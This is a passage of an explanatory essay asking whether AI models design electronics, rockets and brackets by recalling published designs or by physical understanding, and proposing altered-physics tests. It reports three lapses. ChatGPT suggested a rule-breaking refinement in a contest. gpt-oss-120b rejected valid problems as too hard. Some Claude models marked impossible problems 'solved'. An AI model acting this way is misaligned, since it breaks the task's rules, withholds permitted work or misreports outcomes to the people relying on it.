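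In each of those runs, the system searches a component library and reads the manufacturers' data sheets. It then runs its draft schematic through a program that catches errors such as short circuits and unconnected pins, and the same language model reviews the result. If either step finds a problem, the model revises the schematic and the checks start again. The 90% is therefore the success rate of the whole procedure, and the rate for unaided first drafts must be lower unless the checks never helped.

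These tasks also reward adapting published designs. Data sheets usually include a typical application circuit, which shows the capacitors and resistors that a chip needs around it. The system extracts this information, and King and colleagues also based their reference answers on data sheets. A run counts as correct only if its schematic matches the reference, apart from certain allowed variations. An engineer could reasonably work in much the same way, but copying the capacitors from a data sheet doesn't require knowing why the chip needs them. The high score is therefore good evidence that models can adapt and combine known circuits, but weak evidence that they understand electricity.

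The models usually got the overall arrangement of the circuit right and went wrong in details such as the resistors that set a regulator's voltage. A human grader judged that 115 of the 400 runs, across four models, produced non-working circuits. Of these circuits, 59% had a missing, unnecessary or wrong supporting component, 40% had faulty connections between parts of the circuit, and 34% had a supporting component of the wrong value; many had more than one fault.

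*PCBSchemaGen* (2026) describes a system that uses a similar loop, in which a program scores each draft and the model refines the promising ones. With GPT-5.4, the system solved 79.3% of a set of schematic tasks and 70.7% of the hard ones. Its developers also built a physical prototype of a 5,000-watt power converter.

EEBench tests a wider range of electronics work. It tests AI agents, which are models that carry out many steps using software tools, so it too measures more than first drafts. *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* (Posch, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 69.3%, give or take 10 points, and Claude Opus 5 scored about the same. The people who run the benchmark also develop Atopile, a tool for describing circuit boards in code that is intended largely for AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in how agents perform. Posch still saw a large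 gap between a quick prototype and a product that has passed independent review and thorough testing.

### Prototypes that worked the first time

In November 2026, two AI companies described complete devices that their models had designed. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) covers a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet. All three prototypes worked without fixes to their circuitry, which is impressive because a single swapped connection can ruin a board and professional engineers often need a second version.

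However, a working first prototype isn't the same as a first-attempt design, because a model can revise the files many times before anybody builds the device. According to EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026), the model started from a short request and produced the specifications, schematics, layouts, control software and parts lists. As it worked, it moved some of the speakerphone's signals to different chip pins because the copper tracks were too crowded, and it rerouted connections that crossed on the hub.

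Diode Computers, which assembled the devices, was therefore building revised layouts. We can't learn much about the first layouts from the success of the revised ones, since the first had at least some crowded or crossing tracks. The schematics may have needed less revision, but we can't tell from a working device. EconoTimes adds that the builds don't establish whether the devices would be reliable over the long term or meet certification standards.

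OpenAI developed its device in a similar way. The Dutch news site WATTBA reports in *OpenAI zet zijn AI in voor hardwareontwerp* (2026) that two employees had GPT-6 Astra design a working prototype in less than a week, which left plenty of time for revision. People then put the design through several more rounds of checks before a factory could make it.

An outside user had much the same experience on a smaller scale. In *Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), Svensson describes giving the model a one-paragraph request for a synthesizer module that a manufacturer could produce. The model completed the design "after a bit of back and forth". The module is built around a Daisy Seed3, a ready-made electronic board, so the model did not have to design the most complicated part itself.

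Some results from the same autumn are even less like first attempts. Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) reports circuits that beat the best published ones, but Claude had an automated evaluator to score its designs.

### Recent models have practised

A more serious limitation of the newest demonstrations as evidence about general training is that both companies now teach their models this kind of work. Anthropic began testing Claude on basic circuits a little over a year before the November demonstration, when its models couldn't reliably lay out a board. It worked with Diode to train Claude on simple tasks, such as reading a chip's data sheet and working out which other parts the chip needs. This is very close to the skill King and colleagues tested.

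On Diode's blog, Ur Rehman describes several months of work with Anthropic on how good a general-purpose model can become at real electrical engineering. The designs were for hardware that Diode's customers would use in test stands, planes and robots.

OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*, also published in November, is less specific than Anthropic's account. The company says it is "teaching models to support" design, simulation and manufacturing. Teaching could include giving models better tools and instructions as well as training them, so it isn't clear how much of the device's success came from practice on similar tasks.

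A model that has practised designing circuits may still understand the physics, just as a student who designs many circuits may understand them better than one who only reads about them. But the original question was how a model could design something that nobody had trained it to design, and a speakerphone designed by Claude Fable 5.2 is no longer evidence about that. On PCB Gym, an internal test of placing components and routing tracks, Claude Fable 5 scored 25% and Fable 5.2 scored 69%. This improvement doesn't settle the question either, because it could come from more task-specific training or from a generally stronger model.

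The older results are more useful here, even though the designs were worse. When Jansen tested GPT-4 in 2023, there was much less reason to suspect that a developer had trained it specifically on circuits. The same is probably true of most of the models in EngDesign, although their developers have never published full lists of the training data.

### Does success follow the amount of published material?

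If models mainly recall designs, they should do best where the most designs are public. Some results fit this pattern. Models from 2023 did well with Arduino, while stronger models from 2025 failed every analog chip task. Companies tend to keep their analog chip designs secret, and hobbyists rarely design such chips. In EngDesign, models also did much better on digital hardware, which has tens of thousands of public code repositories, than on analog circuits.

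Other results don't fit this pattern well. Digital hardware should have been one of o3's best fields, given all that public code, but o3 passed only 21% there, well below its overall average. Mechanical engineering has an enormous literature of textbooks and handbooks, and o3 passed 24%. o3's best field was robotics, a much younger discipline. None of these studies measured how much material on each field the models had seen, so any ranking of fields by public material is partly guesswork.

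Even if success closely tracked the amount of published material in each field, that wouldn't show whether models rely on physics or recall. The documents that contain amplifier designs also explain how amplifiers work. A model that learned physics from text would therefore learn it best in the fields with the most text, and would show the same pattern as a model that only remembered designs.

Differences in task difficulty, rather than recall or physics, may also explain the uneven scores. King and colleagues found that the failure rate for a circuit rose steeply with the number of components in its reference design (a correlation of 0.86 across the 20 tasks). In one exception, GPT-5.3-Codex got a 32-part radio sensor right in all five runs, but a 23-part sensor with a vehicle-style data connection right in only one of five. EngDesign's tasks weren't matched for difficulty across fields,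 and the mix reflects who volunteered to write them, so the robotics tasks may have been easier than the analog ones.

Fields also differ in how precise a design has to be. A shelf bracket can be twice as thick as necessary and still hold the shelf, so a typical value from memory will often work. Such a value will seldom work for an amplifier, because widening a transistor lets it carry more current but also adds capacitance, which can slow the circuit down. Rough physical intuition would seldom be enough either, since knowing which way a change moves the result doesn't give the exact number. Engineers get that number from calculation or repeated simulation, and EngDesign didn't let the models simulate. The zeros in analog design are therefore evidence against the models' ability to calculate precisely in one attempt, but they don't show whether the models know how a transistor behaves.

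Spatial layout is a separate difficulty from connecting the right pins, which is a matter of logic. Placing components on a board requires keeping track of distances, crossings and free space. Claude Fable 5 scored 25% on layout, far below the 90% that GPT-5.3-Codex reached on schematics, although the tests and the models were different. GPT-5's trouble with long bridges may have a similar cause, since it could include the bracing a bridge needs but attach it to the wrong face of a block.

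A model may also know the right design and fail to write it down in the required form. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SchGen*, point out that ordinary schematic files are hard for a model to generate reliably because they are long, specific to one program and full of geometric detail. Their format lets the model connect pins by name and place parts relative to each other. King and colleagues had their models describe circuits in the programming language Python because netlists, the usual text format for circuits, are scarce in training data, while Python is common. A model that fails with netlists may therefore lack practice with the file format rather than knowledge of circuits, and it is easy to confuse the two when comparing fields.

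## Does relying on remembered designs rule out understanding?

Human engineers reuse known designs for much of their work, and few people would conclude from this that they don't understand what they are building. Yet people debating language models' first designs often treat recall and understanding as opposites, and count any sign of a remembered design against the model.

### How much do engineers reuse?

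Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, gave an influential account of this reuse in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). Two of his terms describe what a designer usually starts with. An operational principle is the way a device's parts work together to do its job. In an aeroplane, an engine drives a fixed wing through the air, and the flow over the wing holds the aeroplane up. A normal configuration is the general shape and arrangement that engineers agree best suits the principle, such as one pair of wings with a tail behind them.

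In normal design, the engineer takes the principle and the configuration as given and improves the details. Before the jet age, designers of aircraft engines assumed that the engine would burn petrol and drive pistons in a four-stroke cycle. They also followed custom in arranging the cylinders of a powerful engine, using a ring if the cylinders were cooled by air and straight rows if they were cooled by liquid. They then worked on saving weight and fuel or adding power, which was often very demanding. The inventors of the turbojet were doing radical design, with no agreed arrangement to start from and no earlier successes to suggest that their engine would work.

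By this standard, RocketBench tests normal design. The model fills in a form with places for a nose cone, fins and parachutes, so the configuration is already settled. A human rocket builder would also fill in much of the form from memory. Vincenti's five case studies are all of normal design too, and most concern very specific problems such as the shape of a wing.

Engineers doing normal design still calculate or test many of the details rather than recalling them, but those details don't always come from physical theory. According to a history of wing design quoted in *eng qua eng*, an online collection of writings about engineering, theory in the 1930s couldn't predict the drag of a wing section, so engineers measured it in wind tunnels. Good aeroplanes of that time therefore depended partly on those measurements.

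Engineers remember procedures as well as designs, including procedures for checking a design. Stacey, Eckert and colleagues argue in *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* (2025) that Vincenti's categories of engineering knowledge, which include design concepts, theoretical tools and quantitative data, leave out methods. One of their examples is failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers assess how a design might fail, how likely and how serious each failure would be, and how they would detect it.

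### What do experts store in memory?

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed chess positions to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory on an empty board. When the positions came from the middle of real games and had about 25 pieces, the master placed roughly 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions.

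The master evidently knew more of the arrangements that occur in real games, rather than having a better memory in general. Chase and Simon used the pauses between placements to split each reconstruction into groups of pieces, which they called chunks. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar types: pawn chains, the usual defensive set-up around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour. A common estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 such patterns.

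Remembering particular games helped much less. In a further test, the master recognised four of nine positions but rebuilt them only slightly more accurately than the other five (83% against 79%). Memory that depends so little on particular games resembles the loosest form of design recall, the general rule of thumb.

The study had only three players, and rebuilding a position isn't the same as choosing a good move. But Chase and Simon suggest the two are connected. Earlier research had found that masters consider no more moves than weaker players but are better at picking which ones to consider. Chase and Simon argue that years of practice turn slow, deliberate reasoning into fast recognition. If they are right, some of what looks like simple recall in an expert began as reasoning.

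Physicists recognise familiar types of problem too, but they group them differently from beginners. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course. The participants sorted the problems by how they would solve them, without actually solving them. The undergraduates tended to group problems by the objects in them, such as blocks on slopes or spinning discs. The doctoral students grouped them by physical law, such as conservation of energy, so problems in the same group could look very different.

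Chi and colleagues then wrote new problems that often belonged in different groups depending on whether they were sorted by appearance or by physical law. One novice grouped two problems under conservation of energy because their wording mentioned energy, although solving them required conservation of momentum. In another study, two experts and two novices said all they could about topics such as inclined planes. One novice described the slope's angle, the friction and the block's mass, and mentioned a physical law only at the end. One expert started with the laws and said when each applied.

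The contrast between experts and novices isn't absolute. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that experts relied mainly on principles but did worse when surface similarities misled them, and that novices, who relied mainly on appearance, could sometimes use principles. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh reused some of Chi's problems and got results that contrast with those of the 1981 study, so the eight undergraduates in that earlier study may not be typical of beginners.

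The sorting studies suggest that how a designer finds a remembered design matters as much as whether the design is remembered. A shelf bracket, a diving board and a balcony look different, but all three are beams held at one end, so the same bending formula applies to each. A designer who notices this and uses knowledge of brackets to design a diving board is using physics as well as memory. A designer who goes by appearance will search their memory only for other diving boards.

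Going by appearance can also make two different problems seem the same. Suppose a 25 mm deep shelf bracket has to hold a measuring instrument instead of books, with the same load and reach as before. The end of the arm sags by

$$\delta = \frac{4FL^3}{Ebh^3} = \frac{4 \times 300 \times 200^3}{200{,}000 \times 5 \times 25^3} \approx 0.6 \text{ mm}$$

where $E$ is the stiffness of steel in newtons per square millimetre and the other symbols have the same meanings as in the bending formula. Nobody would notice that under a row of books. If the instrument can tolerate only 0.1 mm, though, the bar has to be about 46 mm deep. The bracket looks the same and carries the same load, but stiffness now determines its size instead of strength.

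### When memory gets in the way

Remembered designs can also lead people into mistakes. Jansson and Smith (1991) asked student designers to come up with a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Some students also saw a picture of an existing solution with deliberate faults, including features that contradicted the brief. These students tended to repeat the faulty features, even when they were instructed not to. Jansson and Smith called this design fixation. Later experiments on the effect have had mixed results.

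In *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013) gave three of the same problems to 12 teams of master's students. Teams that had learned about fixation beforehand copied fewer features of the example than the control group did.

A lesson on fixation probably teaches students little about why cups spill, so they presumably already knew enough to spot many of the faults but didn't apply that knowledge. Similarly, a copied mistake shows that a language model didn't use the relevant physics on that occasion, but the model may still have learned it.

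### Does the comparison with experts work?

The evidence about human experts supports a simple argument:

1. Expert engineers base many of their designs on ones they remember.
2. Expert engineers understand what they design.
3. Relying on remembered designs is therefore compatible with understanding, so proof that a model recalled a design would not show that the model lacks understanding.

The argument is valid, and both premises are plausible. Vincenti's history supports the claim that engineers rely on earlier designs better than the laboratory studies do, since those studies involved chess positions, textbook problems and student designers. The conclusion removes one reason to doubt that a model understands its designs, but gives no reason to think the model does, since a photocopier can also reproduce a drawing of a bracket without understanding it.

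Sceptics can also reply that we credit engineers with understanding because of what else they can do. An engineer who picks a 25 mm bar from memory can usually say why it stands on edge, estimate the load that would bend it, and change the design for a deeper shelf. People disagree about whether language models can do the same, so the comparison with engineers can't settle the matter.

Recall is also better evidence of understanding in a person than in a model. People have limited memories, and engineering courses teach designs together with the reasons for them, so someone who remembers hundreds of good designs has probably learned a lot of physics. A language model trained on trillions of tokens could memorise far more designs than any engineer without connecting them to the physics.

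This reply relies partly on explanations, which can be misleading. Training text contains many accounts of why engineers set beams on edge, so a model could recall the explanation along with the design. Some capable engineers also find it hard to explain their decisions. A study quoted in *eng qua eng* reports that structural engineers relied heavily on "engineering judgment" but struggled to put it into words.

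One engineer in that study used approximate methods to work out what the answer should be, then set up a computer model to produce it, because building departments and reviewers expect computer analysis. That analysis hadn't produced the design, but the approximate methods were still based on mechanics. So a designer who understands a problem well may still later write an explanation that misdescribes how they reached the answer. Changing a design correctly is better evidence of understanding than such an explanation, at least when textbooks don't commonly discuss the change.

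### Could a large enough memory amount to understanding?

If understanding consists entirely of abilities, then anything with the right abilities has it, however it works inside. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against a similar view of intelligence by imagining a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have stored every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies make sense. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and types the next line.

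The machine can reply sensibly to anything, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and secretly passes each one's moves to the other. The player's games look brilliant, but they aren't evidence that the player is good or bad at chess. Similarly, a copied bracket isn't evidence of whether its designer understands the physics.

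The engineering equivalent of Block's machine would be a catalogue with a good design for every possible request. Suppose a customer can specify ten requirements, each with 100 possible values. The catalogue would need

$$100^{10} = 10^{20}$$

entries, millions of times more than the roughly $6 \times 10^{12}$ tokens in Olmo 3's training data. No language model could have memorised it. Block considers the same objection to the conversation machine, which might need $10^{1500}$ stored conversations, and replies that the argument requires only that the machine be logically possible.

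However, a designer could manage with far less than a complete catalogue. A design for a slightly heavier load will usually work, and rules of thumb can cover many requests. Block similarly suggests that a smaller store combined with a set of tricks might handle conversation as well as most people do. The size of a complete catalogue therefore rules out only recall that stores a separate design for every request. A model with many remembered designs and some good rules of thumb might still do well on ordinary tasks without understanding much physics.

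A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, also disputes Block's conclusion. It agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that this follows from the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. On this view, a system's behaviour could still be enough to judge whether it is intelligent.

### Can understanding depend on how a model works inside?

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) consider both abilities and internal organisation. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts, or the facts about it, are connected. They cite the philosophers Alison Hills and Henk de Regt for the view that this grasp lets someone handle new circumstances and predict what would happen if things were different. They then look inside language models for mechanisms that could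 support such abilities.

They distinguish three levels of understanding. Conceptual understanding means connecting different descriptions of one thing, so that a model treats "wall bracket" and "arm fixed at one end" as related. State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into facts, such as the fact that suppliers sell 25 by 5 mm steel bar, and keeping track of facts that change. Principled understanding means having a general procedure that replaces a long list of separate cases. For the bracket, this would be a single internal procedure that gives the right depth for any load, reach and width. (The bracket examples are not Beckmann and Queloz's.)

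Their main example of principled understanding is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers that wrap around, as the hours on a clock do. The sums wrapped around at 113 instead of 12, so 55 plus 71 gave 13. At first the network memorised the training examples and got most new sums wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers examined the network and found that it had learned to treat the numbers as angles and add them by rotation.

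The network formed the general method while it still held its memorised answers, which later training gradually removed. A network can therefore contain both remembered cases and a general rule. Evidence that a model has memorised some bracket designs wouldn't show that it lacks a general procedure for sizing brackets.

Clock addition is an unusually favourable case, though, because one exact rule gives every answer. A bracket's designer, by contrast, has to consider whether it will bend, sag too far or pull its screws out of the wall. The network also learned the general rule only when training penalised large weights, which pushed it towards simpler solutions.

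Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models also have both general mechanisms and cruder shortcuts. In one study they describe, a model trained on the board game Othello kept an internal record of the board but seemed to rely on it less near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules then worked well enough. Whether a model understands may therefore depend on the task, or even on the stage of the task.

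They also distinguish crystallised understanding, which training has fixed in the network, from fluid understanding, the ability to work out a new principle for a new kind of problem. Normal design depends largely on principles engineers already know, so crystallised understanding might be enough for most of it. The turbojet's inventors probably needed more of the fluid kind.

### What would count as engineering understanding?

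A fair standard should apply equally to people and models. It shouldn't require radical design, which many competent engineers never attempt, or the derivation of every dimension from theory, which the aeroplane builders of the 1930s couldn't manage. A designer could recall the 25 mm shelf bracket and still show an understanding of it through several other abilities:

- Saying what each part does and which dimensions matter most. The bar stands on edge because it is five times as strong that way as it would be lying flat.
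- Predicting the direction and rough size of a change, such as the 35 mm depth that a doubled reach calls for.
- Knowing when the remembered design no longer applies, as when the bracket has to hold a sensitive instrument or the wall is made of weak plaster.
- Finding the cause of a failure and changing the right part. If the screws pull out of the wall, a thicker bar won't help. Suppose the top screw is 50 mm above the bottom of the wall plate and takes all the outward pull. That pull is about 300 × 200 / 50 = 1,200 newtons. Raising the screw to 100 mm on a taller plate would halve it.
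- Recognising the same physics in something that looks different, such as a diving board.

These abilities come in degrees, and someone can have them for brackets but not for amplifiers. Explanations of a standard part and of familiar changes, such as doubling the reach, are the easiest to repeat from a textbook, so they are weaker evidence of understanding. Correct repairs and predictions are stronger evidence, especially when several conditions change at once.

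## Which tests could tell the explanations apart?

A test can distinguish design recall, explicit derivation and an implicit physical model only if they lead to different designs. On a familiar task, like the 25 mm shelf bracket, they mostly lead to the same design, because any remembered design that worked satisfied the same equations. The tester therefore has to change the task so that the remembered design no longer works but a definite correct one still follows from physics.

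### The same rocket under weaker gravity

Gravity is easy to change because it enters a flight calculation as a single number. Suppose a model has to design a rocket that reaches RocketBench's target of 3,048 metres on the K700W motor. Simonds's prompt lists this motor with a total impulse $I$ of 2,249 newton-seconds and a burn time $t$ of 3.5 seconds. The calculation below, which is not Simonds's, ignores air resistance and the loss of mass as the fuel burns, and treats the thrust as constant.

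With nothing opposing it, the motor would bring a rocket of mass $m$ to a speed of $I/m$. Gravity takes away $gt$ during the burn, so the speed when the motor stops is

$$v = \frac{I}{m} - gt$$

The rocket starts from rest and speeds up steadily, so it climbs $vt/2$ during the burn. It then coasts upward for another $v^2/2g$, and its peak height is

$$H = \frac{vt}{2} + \frac{v^2}{2g}$$

On Earth $g$ is 9.81 m/s². Setting $H$ to 3,048 metres and solving for $v$ gives about 228 metres per second, and the mass follows from the first equation:

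$$m = \frac{I}{v + gt} = \frac{2249}{228 + 34.3} \approx 8.6 \text{ kg}$$

Now let $g$ be 3.71 m/s² and keep the motor and target the same. The rocket needs a burnout speed of only about 144 metres per second, so it should be heavier:

$$m = \frac{2249}{144 + 13.0} \approx 14.3 \text{ kg}$$

If the model keeps its Earth design, the rocket leaves the burn at about 249 metres per second and climbs much too high:

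$$H = \frac{249 \times 3.5}{2} + \frac{249^2}{2 \times 3.71} \approx 8{,}800 \text{ m}$$

RocketBench's altitude points run out once a rocket reaches twice the target height, so this one would get none of the 50.

The size of an error can also be informative. A model might reason that weaker gravity allows a heavier rocket, and then keep the rocket's weight in newtons the same as on Earth. The mass would change in the right direction but by far too much, to 22.7 kg, and the rocket would peak at only about 1,150 metres.

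Air resistance would change all of these figures. For a slim rocket 6 cm across with a drag coefficient of 0.5, in air that stays at sea-level density at every height, the right mass drops to about 7.3 kg on Earth and 13.1 kg under the weaker gravity. More importantly for the test, the unchanged Earth design would peak at about 5,900 metres under the weaker gravity instead of 8,800, because drag slows it. A wider rocket would overshoot by even less. Using slim rockets, or thinner air in both versions of the task, would therefore give a clearer result. The loss of fuel matters less. The motor burns about 1.3 kg, and the formulas stay nearly right if $m$ stands for the average mass during the burn.

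### What each explanation predicts

Changing gravity can distinguish recall from physics, but not a written derivation from an implicit physical model. Current models can easily do a calculation like the one above in writing. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an expert audit of six physics benchmarks, found that leading models solve a broad range of well-defined physics problems with near-perfect accuracy. A model that gets 14.3 kg after a page of algebra has shown only that it can derive the answer. To find out whether it also has an implicit physical model, the tester has to run each version of the task twice, once with written working and once without.

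The table gives the mass that a model should choose in each case if it used only one method and ignored drag.

| How the model designs | Earth, working allowed | Earth, no working | Weaker gravity, working allowed | Weaker gravity, no working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design recall | about 8.6 kg | about 8.6 kg | about 8.6 kg | about 8.6 kg |
| Explicit derivation | 8.6 kg | unreliable | 14.3 kg | unreliable |
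| Implicit physical model | near 8.6 kg | near 8.6 kg | near 14.3 kg | near 14.3 kg |

Language models can also mix methods. A language model that calculates when it has room to and otherwise relies on memory would choose 8.6, 8.6, 14.3 and 8.6 kg. Only the last column distinguishes it from a language model with an implicit physical model, and no published rocket test has provided data for that column.

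### Changed constants or changed laws?

An altered-physics test can change a constant, as above, or a law. Changing a constant leaves every textbook formula intact, so a model can pass by putting the new number into the old formula. Changing a law alters the formulas themselves. In one of the imagined worlds that Zhang used for physics questions, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration. A rocket there would stop climbing the moment its motor cut out, and the usual rocket proportions would be of little use. But the tester would also have to decide how parachutes, wind and falling work in such a world. If the prompt leaves any of that out, a model may fail for lack of information.

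Several other things could cause a failure under changed gravity. The model may overlook the new value in a long prompt, which a tester can check by asking it to state the value afterwards. It may start correctly and return to 9.81 halfway through, as models in Zhang's tests sometimes returned to ordinary physics. It may also misjudge how much the body and fins weigh, since RocketBench's form has a box for payload mass but none for total mass. That error would affect the Earth version too, so comparing the model's two designs is a better test. The second rocket should be about 1.7 times as heavy as the first.

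A pass could also mislead, because 3.71 m/s² is the surface gravity of Mars and a model may have read about rockets there. Using a value that belongs to no well-known planet, such as 5.3 m/s², would reduce this risk.

The change also has to affect which design is best. *ArtifactArena* (Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues, 2026) had models design robots that try to push each other off a raised ring in a simulator. It kept the physics the same throughout so that differences in results would come from the robots. Rerunning the contest under weaker gravity would be a poor test, because both robots would lose grip in the same proportion and a design that wins under normal gravity would probably still win.

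It helps to test several changes in physical conditions, chosen so that they call for different corrections. For example, weaker gravity calls for a heavier rocket, while stronger gravity or thicker air calls for a lighter one. A model couldn't pass all of these tests just by learning to make rockets heavier in unfamiliar conditions.

### Unusual goals and materials

A tester can also make remembered designs unhelpful without inventing any physics. Take the steel shelf bracket again, 5 mm wide with the load 200 mm from the wall. Instead of holding 300 newtons safely, it now has to start bending permanently at 300 newtons, perhaps to protect a fragile wall. With steel that yields at 250 newtons per square millimetre, the depth should be

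$$h = \sqrt{\frac{6 \times 300 \times 200}{5 \times 250}} \approx 17 \text{ mm}$$

The standard 25 mm bar wouldn't give way until the load reached about 650 newtons. This goal also removes a weakness of the ordinary bracket task, where any bar thicker than necessary passes.

A model might get this wrong for reasons other than recall. It might add a safety margin by default, or treat the request as a mistake and design an ordinary strong bracket. It might also lack strength figures for an unusual material, so the prompt should supply them. A correct design wouldn't completely rule out recall either, because engineers design some parts to break on purpose, such as the posts of some road signs.

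The wording of the prompt can also steer a design. *ChatGPT as an inventor* (2024) describes a building contest in which a team followed ChatGPT's advice on launching a dart as far as possible. When the distance stopped improving, ChatGPT kept suggesting refinements, including one that broke the rules, and proposed another mechanism only when the team asked for a different idea. It also stuck closely to details of the prompt, such as the list of available materials. That model is now very old, but testers should still vary the list of materials between runs. Otherwise they could mistake copying from the prompt for recall of designs from training.

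Popular rules of thumb also sometimes give the wrong answer in ordinary physics. Semakin, Losev and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models is Shaped by Human Language*, found many such cases in chemistry. A molecule can twist into many shapes, and chemists often expect the shape with more internal hydrogen bonds (weak attractions between parts of the molecule) to be more stable. Semakin and colleagues asked 28 language models to rank the shapes by stability, given the positions of the atoms. Among pairs of shapes with different numbers of hydrogen bonds, the rule held for 715 and failed for 90.

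They also scored the rule on its own. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, counting hydrogen bonds scored 0.16 across all pairs and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.67, so the model was clearly doing more than counting. But on the 90 pairs where the rule fails, the model scored −0.72, meaning it put only about one pair in seven in the right order.

Those 90 pairs may simply be harder. GFN-FF, a general-purpose program that estimates molecular energies from physical formulas, did little better than chance on them. But GPT-6 Astra systematically got them backwards and GFN-FF did not, which suggests that the rule misled the model. An engineering test could use the same method, although ranking molecules is not design. The tester would write down a common rule of thumb, find realistic tasks where it fails, and compare models with a program that applies only that rule.

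### Predicting the effect of a change

Another kind of test is to change one part of a design and have the model predict the result. Suppose someone adds 1 kg to the 8.6 kg rocket on Earth. Anyone could guess that it will fly lower. A model that treats height as inversely proportional to mass would predict a peak of about 2,730 metres. The formulas above give about 2,400 metres, because height is roughly inversely proportional to the square of mass.

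The size of the change is therefore a much better test than its direction, which a model could get right half the time by guessing. Zhang's results support this, since models in the hardest of the imagined worlds almost never got the direction of a change wrong but often got the ratio wrong.

A correct size suggests that the model used physics, but a wrong one may be due only to an arithmetic slip. Testers can often tell whether it is by checking the intermediate steps. In *EngTrace*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) generated engineering problems from 150 templates that also compute every intermediate value. Experts traced most of the wrong answers to calculation errors rather than wrong concepts. For the rocket, a tester could check whether the model gives a burnout speed of 144 metres per second. If it does but then gets the mass wrong, it still has most of the physics right.

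Some systems are bad choices for this test because small changes in a design affect the result too much. Interphyre is a set of two-dimensional physics puzzles that Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*. In one of its tasks, players use a catapult to knock a ball into the air, and changing the drop height by a quarter of a unit can move the landing point by 1.5 to 2 units. On the two hardest levels, first attempts almost always failed, even with GPT-6 Astra. After it experimented in the simulator and kept notes on what worked, it solved 100% of one level and 76% of the other. It probably knew the physical principles from the start but couldn't apply them precisely enough.

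The tester should also ask for both a prediction and a design, because a model may correctly predict that a heavier rocket flies lower and still fail to account for this when it sizes one.

### Making a design larger or smaller

Scaling changes every dimension at once. Suppose the shelf, its bracket and the books on it all become three times as large in every direction. The books weigh 27 times as much, so the load is 8,100 newtons, and it now sits 600 mm from the wall. A model that keeps the proportions of the small bracket would use a bar 15 mm wide and 75 mm deep. The stress at the wall would be

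$$\sigma = \frac{6 \times 8100 \times 600}{15 \times 75^2} \approx 346 \text{ N/mm}^2$$

which is well above the 250 at which the steel starts to bend permanently. Keeping to the original limit of 120 takes a bar about 127 mm deep. The test therefore catches any model that remembers proportions without the reason for them.

This test is less good at detecting a model that remembers the scaling principle. Popular science writers have often explained that weight grows with the cube of length and strength only with the square, usually with giant insects as the example. A model could recall that a large bracket needs to be thicker and guess 100 mm, so the size of the correction matters here too.

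A large change in scale can also introduce effects that the original task didn't involve. A tall thin bar may twist sideways, and the air's viscosity affects a tiny rocket more than a big one. A model may then fail because it doesn't know about the new effect, even though it understands bending or thrust. In some of Gull and colleagues' templates, changing the numbers changes which equation applies. A tester should separate these cases from plain scaling, because they are harder.

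### Planting a flaw

If a model matches each request to the nearest known design, it should produce a design even when the request is impossible. For example, a 30 kg rocket on the K700W motor would climb only about 155 metres even without drag, so it could not reach 3,048 metres. A model that uses physics should flag a request for such a rocket as impossible.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, tested 14 models this way on mechanics problems. They wrote 30 pairs of problems, each with a valid version and an impossible one that differed in a single value or assumption. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. The loads lift its left end by 3.49 mm, but the impossible version includes a gauge reading that puts that end 2.84 mm below where it started. Two independent solution methods confirmed every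 answer.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra rejected all 30 impossible problems, while the small model Haiku 4.5 rejected two. Models that solved more valid problems didn't always reject more impossible ones. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 separate valid problems, three more than GPT-5.5, but rejected seven of the impossible ones, while GPT-5.5 rejected 28.

The main problem with this test is that a model can spot a flaw without reporting it in the expected way. Three recent Claude models missed 12 impossible problems between them, but in 11 of those replies the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected version, and still marked the original "solved". Claude Opus 5 rejected 12 of the 30 impossible problems when the alternative to "solved" was "cannot solve", and all 30 when the alternative was "flawed", with space to name the defect. But three of the four models that Yang and Wang retested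 solved fewer valid problems with the second format.

Rejecting a problem out of caution can also look like recognising that it is impossible. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible problems and 14 valid ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. Without the valid versions, those 10 rejections would have counted in its favour.

A planted flaw distinguishes recall from physics, but it doesn't show which kind of physics the model used, since the model may have found the contradiction by calculating. Flaws taken from common trick questions would be a poor choice, because a model could recognise the trick.

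### Forbidding written calculation

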